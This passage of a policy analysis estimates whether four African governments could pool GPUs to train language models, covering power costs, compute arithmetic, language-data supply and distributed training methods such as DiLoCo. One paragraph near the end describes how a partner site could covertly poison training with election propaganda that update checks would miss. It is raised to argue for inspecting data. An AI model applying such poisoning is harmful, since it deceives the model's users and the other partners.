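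Korir and colleagues also explain why good equipment is underused, which is more useful than the score. Unstable grids, expensive power, hot weather and poor building maintenance can keep a machine switched off. Many institutions also lack people who can manage a group of GPUs, and some machines serve only one department or a small research group. A donor may pay for a server without paying for the electricity and staff it will need for the next five years. However, 83 per cent of respondents said they would take part in a shared African system, so many universities might be willing to lend what they have.

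Nigeria's grid delivers between 5,000 and 6,000 megawatts, less than half of the country's 13,000 megawatts of installed capacity, according to Techpoint Africa. Data centres therefore generate much of their own electricity, at a cost of $0.28 to $0.33 per kilowatt-hour. Diesel generators and batteries can keep a site running during a power cut, but if they fail during a training run, the run loses all progress since the last saved copy of the model.

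Cooling and electrical losses might raise the consumption of an eight-H100 server from 10 kilowatts to 15. At Nigerian prices for self-generated electricity, running the server continuously for a year would cost between $37,000 and $43,000, or about 53 to 62 cents per GPU-hour. Older chips are worse value, since a V100 needs more than three times as much electricity as an H100 for the same amount of arithmetic.

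Electricity is still a fairly small part of the price of a GPU-hour. In May 2026 an H100 cost about $13.55 an hour to rent in Africa and $7.32 on average worldwide, according to Sarah Rees, whose company tracks GPU prices. In the allAfrica article, Rees attributed the gap to limited supply and high energy costs. But the 62 cents for electricity is only a tenth of the $6.23 difference, so limited supply probably explains much more of it.

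A research pool would not need much power by national standards either. A thousand H100s would draw about 2 megawatts, including cooling. That is 0.5 per cent of Rwanda's total generating capacity of 406 megawatts, and 1 per cent of the 200 megawatts of data centre capacity that Nigeria wants within five years. Whitehead reports that the chairman of Nigeria's governing party has asked where the power for that target will come from. That is a fair question, but a research pool's main power concerns would be whether the supply is steady and who pays the bill.

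Cooling limits where GPUs can be installed. A single H100 server gives off as much heat as a whole rack of ordinary equipment in many older data centres, so a building with plenty of empty racks may still be unable to take GPUs. Kasi designed its racks for 10 to 100 kilowatts each and uses liquid cooling, which Techpoint Africa says is not yet standard in the industry. The companies behind the South African B300 cluster named power density, cooling and slow hardware deliveries as their main bottlenecks.

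### A low and a high estimate

The table lists the main machines and sites in the four countries. "By paying" means a government would have to rent the GPUs or otherwise compensate their owner.

| Country | Machine or site | Owner or operator | GPUs | Status in late 2026 | Could a government commit them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Taouey | State | 48 V100s | In service by September 2025 | Yes |
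| Senegal | Diamniadio data centre | State | Not published, perhaps none | Open since 2021 | Yes, if it has any |
| Nigeria | Shared compute at Galaxy Backbone | State, with Gates Foundation support | Not published | Launched June 2026 | Probably, if the foundation agrees |
| Nigeria | Kasi Cloud | Private, with the sovereign wealth fund as partner | Not published | Open since May 2026 | By paying |
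| Nigeria | Nxtra | Airtel | A first batch, number not published | Under construction, latest target 2028 | By paying |
| Nigeria | Ikeja, second phase | MTN | Not published | Due late 2026, opening unconfirmed | By paying |
| Nigeria | AGH Cloud | Udu Technologies | Not published | Running | By paying |
| Nigeria and Kenya | Cassava sites | Cassava | A share of up to 12,000 | Planned, arrivals unconfirmed | By paying |
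| Kenya | University and government machines | Public | None documented | Unknown | Yes, if they exist |
| Rwanda | University and government machines | Public | None documented | Unknown | Yes, if they exist |

The low estimate includes only state-owned GPUs with a known count. These are Taouey's 48 V100s, equivalent to about six H100s. The estimate is almost certainly too low, because Nigeria is unlikely to launch a national AI computing service without any GPUs.

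The high estimate is about 1,000 H100s by the end of 2027, and it depends on several generous guesses. It assumes that Galaxy Backbone has 200, the most that the $7.5 million fund could have bought, and that universities and agencies in Kenya and Rwanda have another 50 between them. It also assumes that Cassava divides 12,000 GPUs evenly among Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco and delivers half of them by the end of 2027. Nigeria and Kenya would together have 3,000, and if governments rented a quarter of those, the pool would gain 750. At the African price that Rees gave, 750 H100s would cost about $89 million a year before any discount, and no government has offered money on that scale.

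Without the rented GPUs, the high estimate falls to about 250, so the machines that the four governments control today are probably equivalent to between six and 250 H100s. Most of that uncertainty comes from the unpublished number at Galaxy Backbone. All these figures assume that the GPUs run around the clock. If power cuts, repairs and staff shortages kept them idle 30 per cent of the time, the pool would do the work of about four H100s at the low end and 700 at the high end, which includes the rented GPUs.

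## How large a model could the pooled chips train?

With 1,000 H100s, the high estimate for the end of 2027, the four countries could train a model with eight billion parameters from scratch in about three weeks, or one with 34 billion in about three months. Leading models take far more computing power, although Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its recent models had used less than outsiders assumed. Developers will probably run out of text in African languages well before they run out of computing power.

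### The arithmetic of a training run

Before training, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. The estimate of the compute behind N-ATLAS rested on a standard approximation for the amount of arithmetic:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The time then depends on the machines:

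seconds = training FLOP ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed × fraction of that speed achieved)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour.

Each of these factors is rough. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. And it covers only the first stage of training, in which the model reads text. Leading models then go through reinforcement learning, which teaches them, among other things, to solve science problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

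Peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The 989 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit rating, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses, is 1,979 trillion, so a team that managed to train in 8-bit could in principle halve its training time.

The 40 per cent is a little optimistic. GPUs lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models further training in 20 African languages on up to 64 H100s, and the GPUs reached between 26 and 34 per cent of their peak speed.

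### An eight-billion-parameter model

Suppose a team wants to improve an existing eight-billion-parameter model by training it on 10 billion more tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or about 340 GPU-hours. One server with eight H100s would finish in 42 hours. At the African rental price of $13.55 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $4,600.

Yu and colleagues ran a larger version of this job. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1, also with eight billion parameters, on 64 H100s for 18 hours. The length of the run and the size of each batch imply about 30 billion tokens. For that many tokens, the formula gives 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which matches the total they reported. The run took 1,156 GPU-hours, compared with the estimate of about 1,000 at 40 per cent use.

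The choice of starting model mattered more than the extra 156 GPU-hours. On school mathematics problems in Yoruba, the Llama model's score rose from 7 to 20 out of 100. Qwen 3, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 6 to 35 with slightly less compute. It also kept its score on a test of general knowledge in English, while Llama's fell from 66 to 58. The five final runs together took about 6,000 GPU-hours, or a month on a single eight-GPU server, not counting many trial runs to choose the settings.

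Training a model of the same size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, would take 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by the formula. That is about 505,000 GPU-hours, or 21 days on 1,000 H100s. It is more than twice the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, because GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a model took to train.

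African researchers often have to use older chips, and Manouan and colleagues describe much of the continent's stock as several generations behind. The table gives the times for several machines, assuming that each A100 runs at 150 trillion FLOP a second in practice and each V100 at 50 trillion, which is 40 per cent of its peak of 125 trillion.

| Machines | Further training, 10 billion tokens | From scratch, 15 trillion tokens | Largest model in 90 days on 15 trillion tokens |
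|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 20 minutes | 21 days | 34 billion parameters |
| 1,000 A100s | 53 minutes | 56 days | 13 billion |
| 250 H100s | 81 minutes | 84 days | 8.5 billion |
| 8 H100s (one server) | 42 hours | 7 years | 0.3 billion |
| 48 V100s (Taouey) | 56 hours | 9.5 years | 0.2 billion |

These times assume that the GPUs are in one building and never stop. If they were idle 30 per cent of the time, the run on 1,000 H100s would take 30 days and the run on 250 would take 120 days. Spreading the GPUs across distant sites would slow training further.

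The row for 250 H100s is the most relevant to the October proposal, since 250 is the most that the four governments are likely to control without renting. Up to 200 of those would be at Galaxy Backbone in Nigeria. If Nigeria has that many, it could train the eight-billion-parameter model alone in 105 days, and adding the other countries' chips would shorten that by three weeks. Most of the gain from increasing 250 GPUs to 1,000 comes from renting, which any one country could do if it had the money.

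### The leading models

Companies usually keep secret how much compute they use to train their models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about 40 years. It also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lower figure for the company's own models. He wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and many far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So 1,000 H100s could do the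 arithmetic for most of these models in eight years or less.

The lower end of the range is less certain. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic wants regulators to lower a legal threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and McCandlish expects this could bring more Claude models under regulation. Some of those models therefore presumably used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A run of that size would take 1,000 H100s about ten months, which is slow but not absurd.

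The largest Claude models may still be well above the limit, since McCandlish referred only to "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the backslashN post, guesses that training Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take 24 years on 1,000 H100s. Nesov also guesses 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for a model that Anthropic might start training in 2027. Both guesses come from outside Anthropic but are consistent with what the company disclosed.

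A small total also doesn't mean an outsider could repeat the run. Kaplan attributes the small total to rapid progress in algorithms, but 机器之心 reports an accompanying warning that a developer still needs huge amounts of compute for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A team in Abuja or Nairobi that didn't know Anthropic's methods would have to discover them, which would probably account for most of the cost. Still, as better methods become public, a pool of fixed size can train a better model each year, even if it never catches up with the leading developers.

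### Memory

Extra time can make up for slow chips but not for too little memory. A single H100 could do the arithmetic for the 10-billion-token job in two weeks, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold the model during training.

Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for the pending change, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide the size of each change. A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100. V100s have 16 or 32 gigabytes, so the same model needs eight of the smaller version or four of the larger. These are minimums because the GPUs also need room for intermediate results.

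A model too large for one GPU's memory can be split between GPUs in the same building. *Sunflower* (2025), a project on Ugandan languages, used software that gives each GPU only a share of the parameters, pending changes and averages. Its team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on four H200s in about six hours, and a 32-billion-parameter one on eight in about eight hours. By the usual method, even the smaller model needs 224 gigabytes of memory on each GPU, and an H200 has 141. The GPUs must keep fetching the missing parts from each other, so the method depends on fast connections.

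Pooling sites does not automatically pool their memory. In the simplest kind of joint training, every site keeps a full copy of the model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size. A site with 20 H100s has 1,600 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 100 billion parameters. A 400-billion-parameter model would need 80 H100s at every site. Memory is a bigger constraint for mixture-of-experts models, because each site has to store all the parameters even though the model uses only a fraction of them for each token.

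Awarri's 8-bit averages cut the memory requirement to 10 bytes per parameter. A team can also save memory by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small set of extra ones, which takes little more memory than inference. This works well for adapting a model to a task but doesn't help train one from scratch, which requires changing every parameter.

### The supply of text and speech

Yu and colleagues counted the text in three large public collections, drawn mostly from the web. The table shows their totals for the main African languages of the four countries, and how long it would take to train an eight-billion-parameter model on all of it once.

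| Language | Country | Tokens | H100 time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Kenya | 2.9 billion | 98 hours |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 500 million | 17 hours |
| Kinyarwanda | Rwanda | 481 million | 16 hours |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 318 million | 11 hours |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 258 million | 9 hours |
| Wolof | Senegal | 18 million | 37 minutes |

Together these six languages have about 4.5 billion tokens. One eight-GPU server could train the model on all of them in 19 hours. The collections contain almost no text in smaller languages, with about 2 million tokens of Luo and 1.4 million of Kikuyu, both spoken by millions of Kenyans.

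The Hausa count is probably too low, because it includes nothing from FineWeb2, the main collection for most of the other languages. Other totals would be too high if some pages appear in more than one collection. Newspapers, publishers and government archives also hold text that was never put online. But even if the true supply were ten times larger, it would be 45 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of the 15 trillion in the from-scratch example.

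A model that the four countries trained from scratch would therefore learn mostly from English and other widely written languages, as Llama did. Its builders could still choose and publish the data, set their own licence and design a tokeniser that suits African words. Llama's tokeniser does not appear to suit them. Yu and colleagues needed 7,406 training steps with Llama and about 6,000 with Google's Gemma 3, presumably because Llama's tokeniser cut the same text into more pieces. Every extra piece takes computing time, both in training and whenever somebody uses the model.

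A team that wanted to rely mainly on local text would have to build a much smaller model. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a South African model with 125 million parameters, which took about 27 hours to train from scratch on about 3.8 billion tokens, repeated five times. Even in that collection, Afrikaans makes up 65 per cent of the tokens and English 19 per cent, while isiNdebele has fewer than a million.

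Researchers can stretch the supply in several ways. Yu and colleagues repeated scarce text up to five times and added computer code, mathematics and 324 million tokens of machine translation. Training the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on web text alone lowered its score in African-language mathematics from 24.1 to 23.8, but including code, mathematics and translations raised it to 30.9. Repetition also helped somewhat with Wolof. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on data that included the 18 million Wolof tokens scored 15.8 on the mathematics problems, up from 8.4 before training, but gained only about one point on general knowledge in Wolof.

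Speech could add more new material than repetition can. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces 9,000 words an hour, so a Wolof radio station with eight hours of talk a day would broadcast about 26 million words a year, more than all the Wolof text in the three collections. Getting the station's permission and transcribing the recordings would take people and a few GPUs, though automatic transcription works badly in languages with little data.

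More text does not guarantee a good system either. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a collection of text and speech in 40 African languages and a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to translate them. The evaluation excluded nine languages because they had too little training data or the standard test did not cover them. On a scale that measures overlap with a human translation, the model scored 31 in Yoruba, against 21 for Google Translate, but only 25 in Kinyarwanda, against 70. Kinyarwanda has nearly twice as much text as Yoruba in the count by Yu and colleagues, so the quality of the data and the choice of model must matter too.

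### Which work needs a pool

A single country can already do most of the research that African language groups publish. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports experiments on hundreds of translation models using a single V100, and Senegal has 48 V100s. One modern server can fine-tune models of up to about 30 billion parameters, or train them further on all the text that exists in a given African language. Kenya and Rwanda have no documented public server of this kind, but either could rent one, or buy one for less than $500,000.

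Meka is therefore too pessimistic in writing that Africa's 2,000 GPUs "can support only a handful of meaningful AI projects". If they were H100s, they could complete about 35 of the from-scratch runs in a year, or about 50,000 of the smaller jobs. The remark is fair only if "meaningful" projects must compete with Meta or OpenAI.

Raymond Ononiwu, who runs a company building AI infrastructure in Rwanda, argues that most countries need machines for inference and perhaps some capacity to fine-tune smaller models, but should leave training leading models to others (Singh and Ononiwu, 2026, *An African Perspective for Building AI for Global South*). He has a commercial interest in such infrastructure, but the arithmetic mostly supports his argument.

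A pool becomes useful for training models of roughly 8 to 34 billion parameters from scratch on trillions of tokens, which would take years on one server. It would also help with large batches of separate jobs, such as translating 100 billion tokens of English into Hausa with a 30-billion-parameter model. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so the translation would need about 17,000 GPU-hours at 10 per cent of the chips' peak speed. It would take three months on one server and less than three days on 250 H100s. Each site could translate its own share without exchanging anything with the others until the end.

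The four countries still could not train a leading model. Cassava's is the only African plan that comes near the necessary scale, but the company plans to rent out its 15,000 proposed GPUs. If all of them were H100s and were used for nothing else, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six and a half months, and one the size of Grok 4's in two years and eight months.

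## Can chips in four countries train one model together?

Chips in four countries can train one model together if the sites exchange updates only rarely. Over 10-gigabit links, the 21-day run on 1,000 H100s would take more than two years if the sites exchanged updates after every step, as GPUs in one building do. With low-communication training, it would take about 23 days. Companies and volunteers have already trained large models over the public internet, so the network is probably not the main obstacle. A bigger problem is that most of the chips the four governments might control are in Nigeria, so connecting the rest would save little time.

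### Why distance slows training

In the simplest kind of joint training, each site has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing in which direction and how strongly to change each parameter to reduce the error. The sites then average their gradients and each applies the same correction, so their copies stay identical. No site can start the next step before then, because the next gradient depends on the corrected parameters.

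For a model with eight billion parameters, the gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Engineers usually average gradients by arranging the sites in a ring. Each site splits its gradient into pieces, which pass from neighbour to neighbour around the ring, first to add them up and then to share the totals. With n sites, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient. For four sites, that is 1.5 × 16, or 24 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so one exchange takes about 19 seconds.

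A training step that covers 4 million tokens needs 1.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which 1,000 H100s finish in about half a second at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.75 million such steps, so waiting 19 seconds at each one adds 833 days to the 21 days of computing.

The table shows the total time for this run at several link speeds.

| Link speed per second | One exchange | Exchange every step | Every 30 steps | Every 500 steps |
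|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 megabits | 16 minutes | 114 years | 3.9 years | 104 days |
| 1 gigabit | 3.2 minutes | 23 years | 299 days | 38 days |
| 10 gigabits | 19 seconds | 2.3 years | 49 days | 23 days |
| 100 gigabits | 2 seconds | 104 days | 24 days | 21 days |

These figures assume four sites with 250 H100s each, links that carry no other traffic and run at full speed in both directions, and GPUs that sit idle during every exchange. Real links are slower than their rated speed, but good software can send data while the GPUs are still working.

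The table also leaves out delay, the time a signal takes to travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of fibre in a millisecond, and the cable route between Lagos and Nairobi is probably at least 10,000 kilometres long, so a signal takes 50 milliseconds or more each way. An exchange between four sites in a ring needs six hops in a row, which would take at least 0.3 seconds per step and add 13 days to the run. More bandwidth would not reduce this delay, so the sites have to exchange data less often.

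### DiLoCo

Most recent work on low-communication training builds on a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, who worked at Google DeepMind, adapted it from techniques for training on mobile phones. It has two loops, one inside the other:

1. All the sites start with the same shared parameters, w.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own data, using an ordinary training algorithm. These are the inner steps. Site i ends up with its own parameters, w<sub>i</sub>.
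3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved, w<sub>i</sub> − w, and the sites average these changes.
4. An outer step updates the shared parameters, and every site starts again from the result.

The outer step uses a rule called Nesterov momentum, which carries some of the previous movement forward. With the settings that Douillard and colleagues recommend, it is:

v<sub>new</sub> = w + 0.7 × (average change)

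w<sub>new</sub> = v<sub>new</sub> + 0.9 × (v<sub>new</sub> − v<sub>old</sub>)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and the four sites move it to 1.10, 1.12, 1.06 and 1.12. The average change is 0.10, so v<sub>new</sub> is 1.07. In the first round v<sub>old</sub> is the starting value of 1.00, so the new shared value is 1.07 + 0.9 × 0.07, or 1.133, which is further than any site moved it. The rule is based on the idea that when the sites agree on a direction, the parameter should probably keep moving that way. In the DiLoCo experiments, it worked much better than plain averaging.

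The main experiment used a model with 150 million parameters and eight sites that synchronized every 500 steps. The researchers measured perplexity on text the model had not seen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing. One site making eight times as many updates with small batches reached 14.72, so the model learned somewhat more from each token than with DiLoCo, but training took eight times as long.

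Longer intervals between exchanges make the model slightly worse. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent. When Douillard and colleagues gave each site text on different topics, the final model was about as good as with randomly mixed data. This suggests that Kenya could train on Swahili and Nigeria on Hausa while sharing only changes to the parameters. But topics in one web collection differ much less than two languages do, so somebody would need to test this first.

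The largest model in those experiments had only 400 million parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token, for two, four and eight copies of each model that exchanged updates every 30 steps. With four copies, the loss was 2.0 per cent higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, 0.7 per cent higher at 550 million and 0.3 per cent higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo had a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at 2.4 billion.

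The penalty shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for an eight-billion-parameter model, but the evidence doesn't quite cover the four-country run. Charles and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter in most of their runs, whereas the four-country run would use 1,875 (15 trillion tokens for eight billion parameters). They also exchanged updates every 30 steps, which would make the four-country run last 49 days over 10-gigabit links. The 23-day figure assumes exchanges every 500 steps, which the 2023 experiments tested only on small models.

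### Later methods

Researchers have since found ways to send less data at a time and avoid waiting for it. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) splits the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version a few steps later. In the four-country run, 500 steps take about four minutes. Spreading the 24 gigabytes over that time would need a steady 0.8 gigabits a second, less than a tenth of the capacity of a 10-gigabit link. The GPUs would hardly have to wait.

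Streaming still requires all the sites to keep pace with each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes how a team at Google removed that requirement. The sites communicate through a central program, which runs on ordinary processors, instead of directly with each other. The program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, merges what it has and sends the result back. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that has crashed misses that round.

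The team compared this method with ordinary training on models of two, five and nine billion parameters, and the test scores were about the same at each size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a larger run, in which Google used the same method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It reports that the model matched one trained in a single data centre. This run is the closest published parallel to the Nigerian proposal in number of sites and link speed. But Google presumably had the same software and engineers at all four sites, which Nigeria and its partners would not have.

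Another approach is to compress the updates. In SparseLoCo, each site divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block, rounded to two bits. It adds the rest to its next update, so small but steady changes to a parameter accumulate until they are sent. Even counting the data needed to give each change's position, this cuts the data sent by a factor of 146 compared with sending every change at four bytes.

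For the four-country run, each update would shrink to about 0.22 gigabytes, and a site could download the other three sites' updates in half a second on a 10-gigabit link. The sites could then exchange updates at the well-tested interval of every 30 steps and lose less than a day over the whole run.

### Models trained over the internet

SparseLoCo comes from the makers of Covenant-72B, which in March 2026 was the largest model that separate participants had trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run and compares it with two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. That summer, a company called Pluralis Research followed with Pluralis-8B, which *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes.

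| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Machines at one time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | GPUs computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not given | Not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each | GPUs computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 60 from volunteers and 44 from the company | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of rated speed |

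Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by the standard formula, two-thirds as much as training an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. On average, 17 participants contributed to each round. If each had eight B200s, which are a little over twice as fast as H100s, they supplied the equivalent of about 300 H100s. By paying strangers through a blockchain, the organisers gathered at least as much computing power as the four governments probably control.

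The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues report speed limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but those figures can't be right for a 72-billion-parameter model. With the compression they describe, each update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes. To finish in 70 seconds, a participant would need more than 4 gigabits a second. Perhaps the speeds were in megabytes, or applied to each of the eight GPUs. Anyone who planned a pool around the published numbers would buy links that were much too slow.

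Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25. Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters, scored 65.6, and LLM360's K2, with 65 billion, scored 65.5. Covenant-72B did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6 against 84.3 and 82.9. These comparisons are weak evidence about the training method, because the three models learned from different text and Llama 2 had almost twice as much of it as Covenant-72B. But they show that training over the internet can produce a competent model of this size. Earlier attempts had not done so. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 on MMLU, and Consilience scored 24.2, which is no better than guessing.

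In Pluralis-8B, by contrast, no participant held the whole model. The company divided its 32 layers into seven stages, and each machine held one stage and passed its results to a machine holding the next. A consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory was therefore enough to take part. However, the machines had to exchange data constantly, even within a single step. One sequence of text would normally send 671 megabits across each boundary between stages, which would take several seconds on a home connection. Avraham and colleagues cut this about a hundredfold by designing the model so that what passed between stages could be described with far fewer numbers.

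The company also ran a reference version on an ordinary cluster, but only for 27,000 steps, against 60,000 for Pluralis-8B. The reference version had slightly lower loss over those steps, but it used the same compressed design, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from compression. The Pluralis-8B run was also small. Its machines had a combined rated speed of about 40 H100s, and it used only 4 per cent as much computing as the 15-trillion-token example.

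Pluralis has since applied similar ideas to the further training of existing models, which is what most African language groups do. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over links of about 200 megabits a second, compression made such training more than 40 times faster than uncompressed training, without making the model worse. A team with one eight-GPU server would have no reason to do this training over the internet.

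### A test on public supercomputers

All of these runs used machines that did little else. Government and university machines usually have queues of other people's jobs, and a test published in October 2026 shows how much harder this makes joint training. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model with 0.6 billion parameters on three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. The sites were up to 7,400 kilometres apart and had different chips, software and queues.

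The three-site run worked, but its model reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for ordinary training on Snellius alone, which means its loss was about 6 per cent higher. An earlier run with just Snellius and LUMI reached 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, while Snellius alone needed under six. Charles and colleagues found a penalty of only 0.7 per cent for a model of nearly the same size with four copies, after searching for the best settings at each size. Palanciyan and colleagues did no such search and exchanged every 100 steps instead of every 30, so better settings could probably close much of the gap. A new team in Abuja or Nairobi should still expect its first results to be closer to those of Palanciyan and colleagues.

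Their transfers were also slow. In a separate test at LUMI, two groups of machines exchanged updates of about 1.4 gigabytes each. A 10-gigabit link could carry an update that size in just over a second, but sending and receiving took about 95 seconds, partly because the software packed the model as 310 separate pieces. If the time grew in proportion to the size of the model, an eight-billion-parameter model would need 18 minutes per exchange, and exchanging every 500 steps would add three months to the run.

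Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that training across sites is for now "operational rather than competitive". It lets researchers combine allocations that are each too small for a large run, but one machine of the same total size would work better.

### Different chips, missing sites and bad updates

The four countries' chips would not match, and the slowest would hold up the rest if every site had to do the same amount of work. In the supercomputer test, giving Snellius and LUMI equal batches left the faster H100s at Snellius idle for 75 per cent of each round. Giving Snellius larger batches cut that to 8 per cent. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team combined two types of Google's own chips, with the slowest group 18 per cent behind the fastest, and added random differences in speed. When the system waited for every group, the chips were busy 84 per cent of the time. Merging updates as they arrived,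 with a short wait for late ones, raised that to 100 per cent with no loss in quality. Without the wait, average scores on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4.

The gaps in Africa are far wider than 18 per cent. Senegal's Taouey, with the power of about six H100s, would finish 12 steps while a site with 250 H100s finished 500. Adding Taouey to 1,000 H100s would shorten the 21-day run by about three hours. Its 48 GPUs would be more useful for separate, smaller jobs.

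The case for joint training is also weaker if one country has most of the chips. If Nigeria has 200 of the 250 H100s that the four governments might control, adding the other 50 would shorten the eight-billion-parameter run only from 105 days to 86, assuming the sites exchange data every 500 steps over 10-gigabit links.

Alternatively, the pool could keep training for 105 days and use the extra computing to make a better model. In the ordinary runs by Charles and colleagues, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times as much computing and lowered the loss by about 5 per cent. At that rate, 25 per cent more computing would lower it by about 1 per cent. If training across sites raised the loss by 0.3 per cent, nearly a third of that gain would disappear. If it raised the loss by 6 per cent, as in the supercomputer test, the four countries would end up with a worse model than Nigeria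 could train by itself. Joint training makes much more sense if each country has a similar number of GPUs.

Sites that drop out are less of a problem, which matters in countries with frequent power cuts. When Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded half of all updates, perplexity rose by only 2.1 per cent. A site whose update was lost continued training from its own parameters. In the Pluralis run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly, then recovered without intervention.

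When a site drops out, its share of the data may also be lost. Palanciyan and colleagues solved this by lending each site a small block of text at a time. If the site stopped reporting, the loan expired and another site got the block. Sites dropped out four times during the 24-hour run, and the system took back 1.2 per cent of the blocks without losing any or using any twice. It also rejected updates from returning sites if they were based on an old version of the model.

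Bad updates are harder to deal with than missing ones. They could come from a faulty GPU, a mistake in preparing the data or deliberate sabotage. The Covenant-72B organisers had to plan for this because anyone could join. Their system tested updates by applying them to the model and checking whether the loss fell on a small sample of text. To catch people who copied someone else's work, it also compared how much an update improved the model on the participant's assigned text and on other text. It then scaled every update to a typical size so that none could dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and the system used 17.

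Four governments would know who was taking part and could run much simpler checks. But these checks are meant to catch updates that make the model worse in general. A site that secretly added training text to make the model repeat propaganda about one election would probably pass, because its updates would still improve the model on almost everything else. To prevent that, the partners would have to inspect each other's training data.

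### The links between the four countries

Public research networks are the obvious choice to carry a public pool's traffic. WACREN connects universities in West and Central Africa, and the UbuntuNet Alliance connects those in the east and south. Until recently, most traffic between the two regions went through Europe, according to GÉANT, the association of European research networks. WACREN has opened a direct link from Lagos to Cape Town, where it connects to the South African research networks. Africa Briefing's *Africa research networks first link* gives its speed as 10 gigabits a second. Planners had wanted such a link since 2011, according to GÉANT's *Africa's Research and Education Networks achieve historic Lagos-Cape Town Interconnection*.

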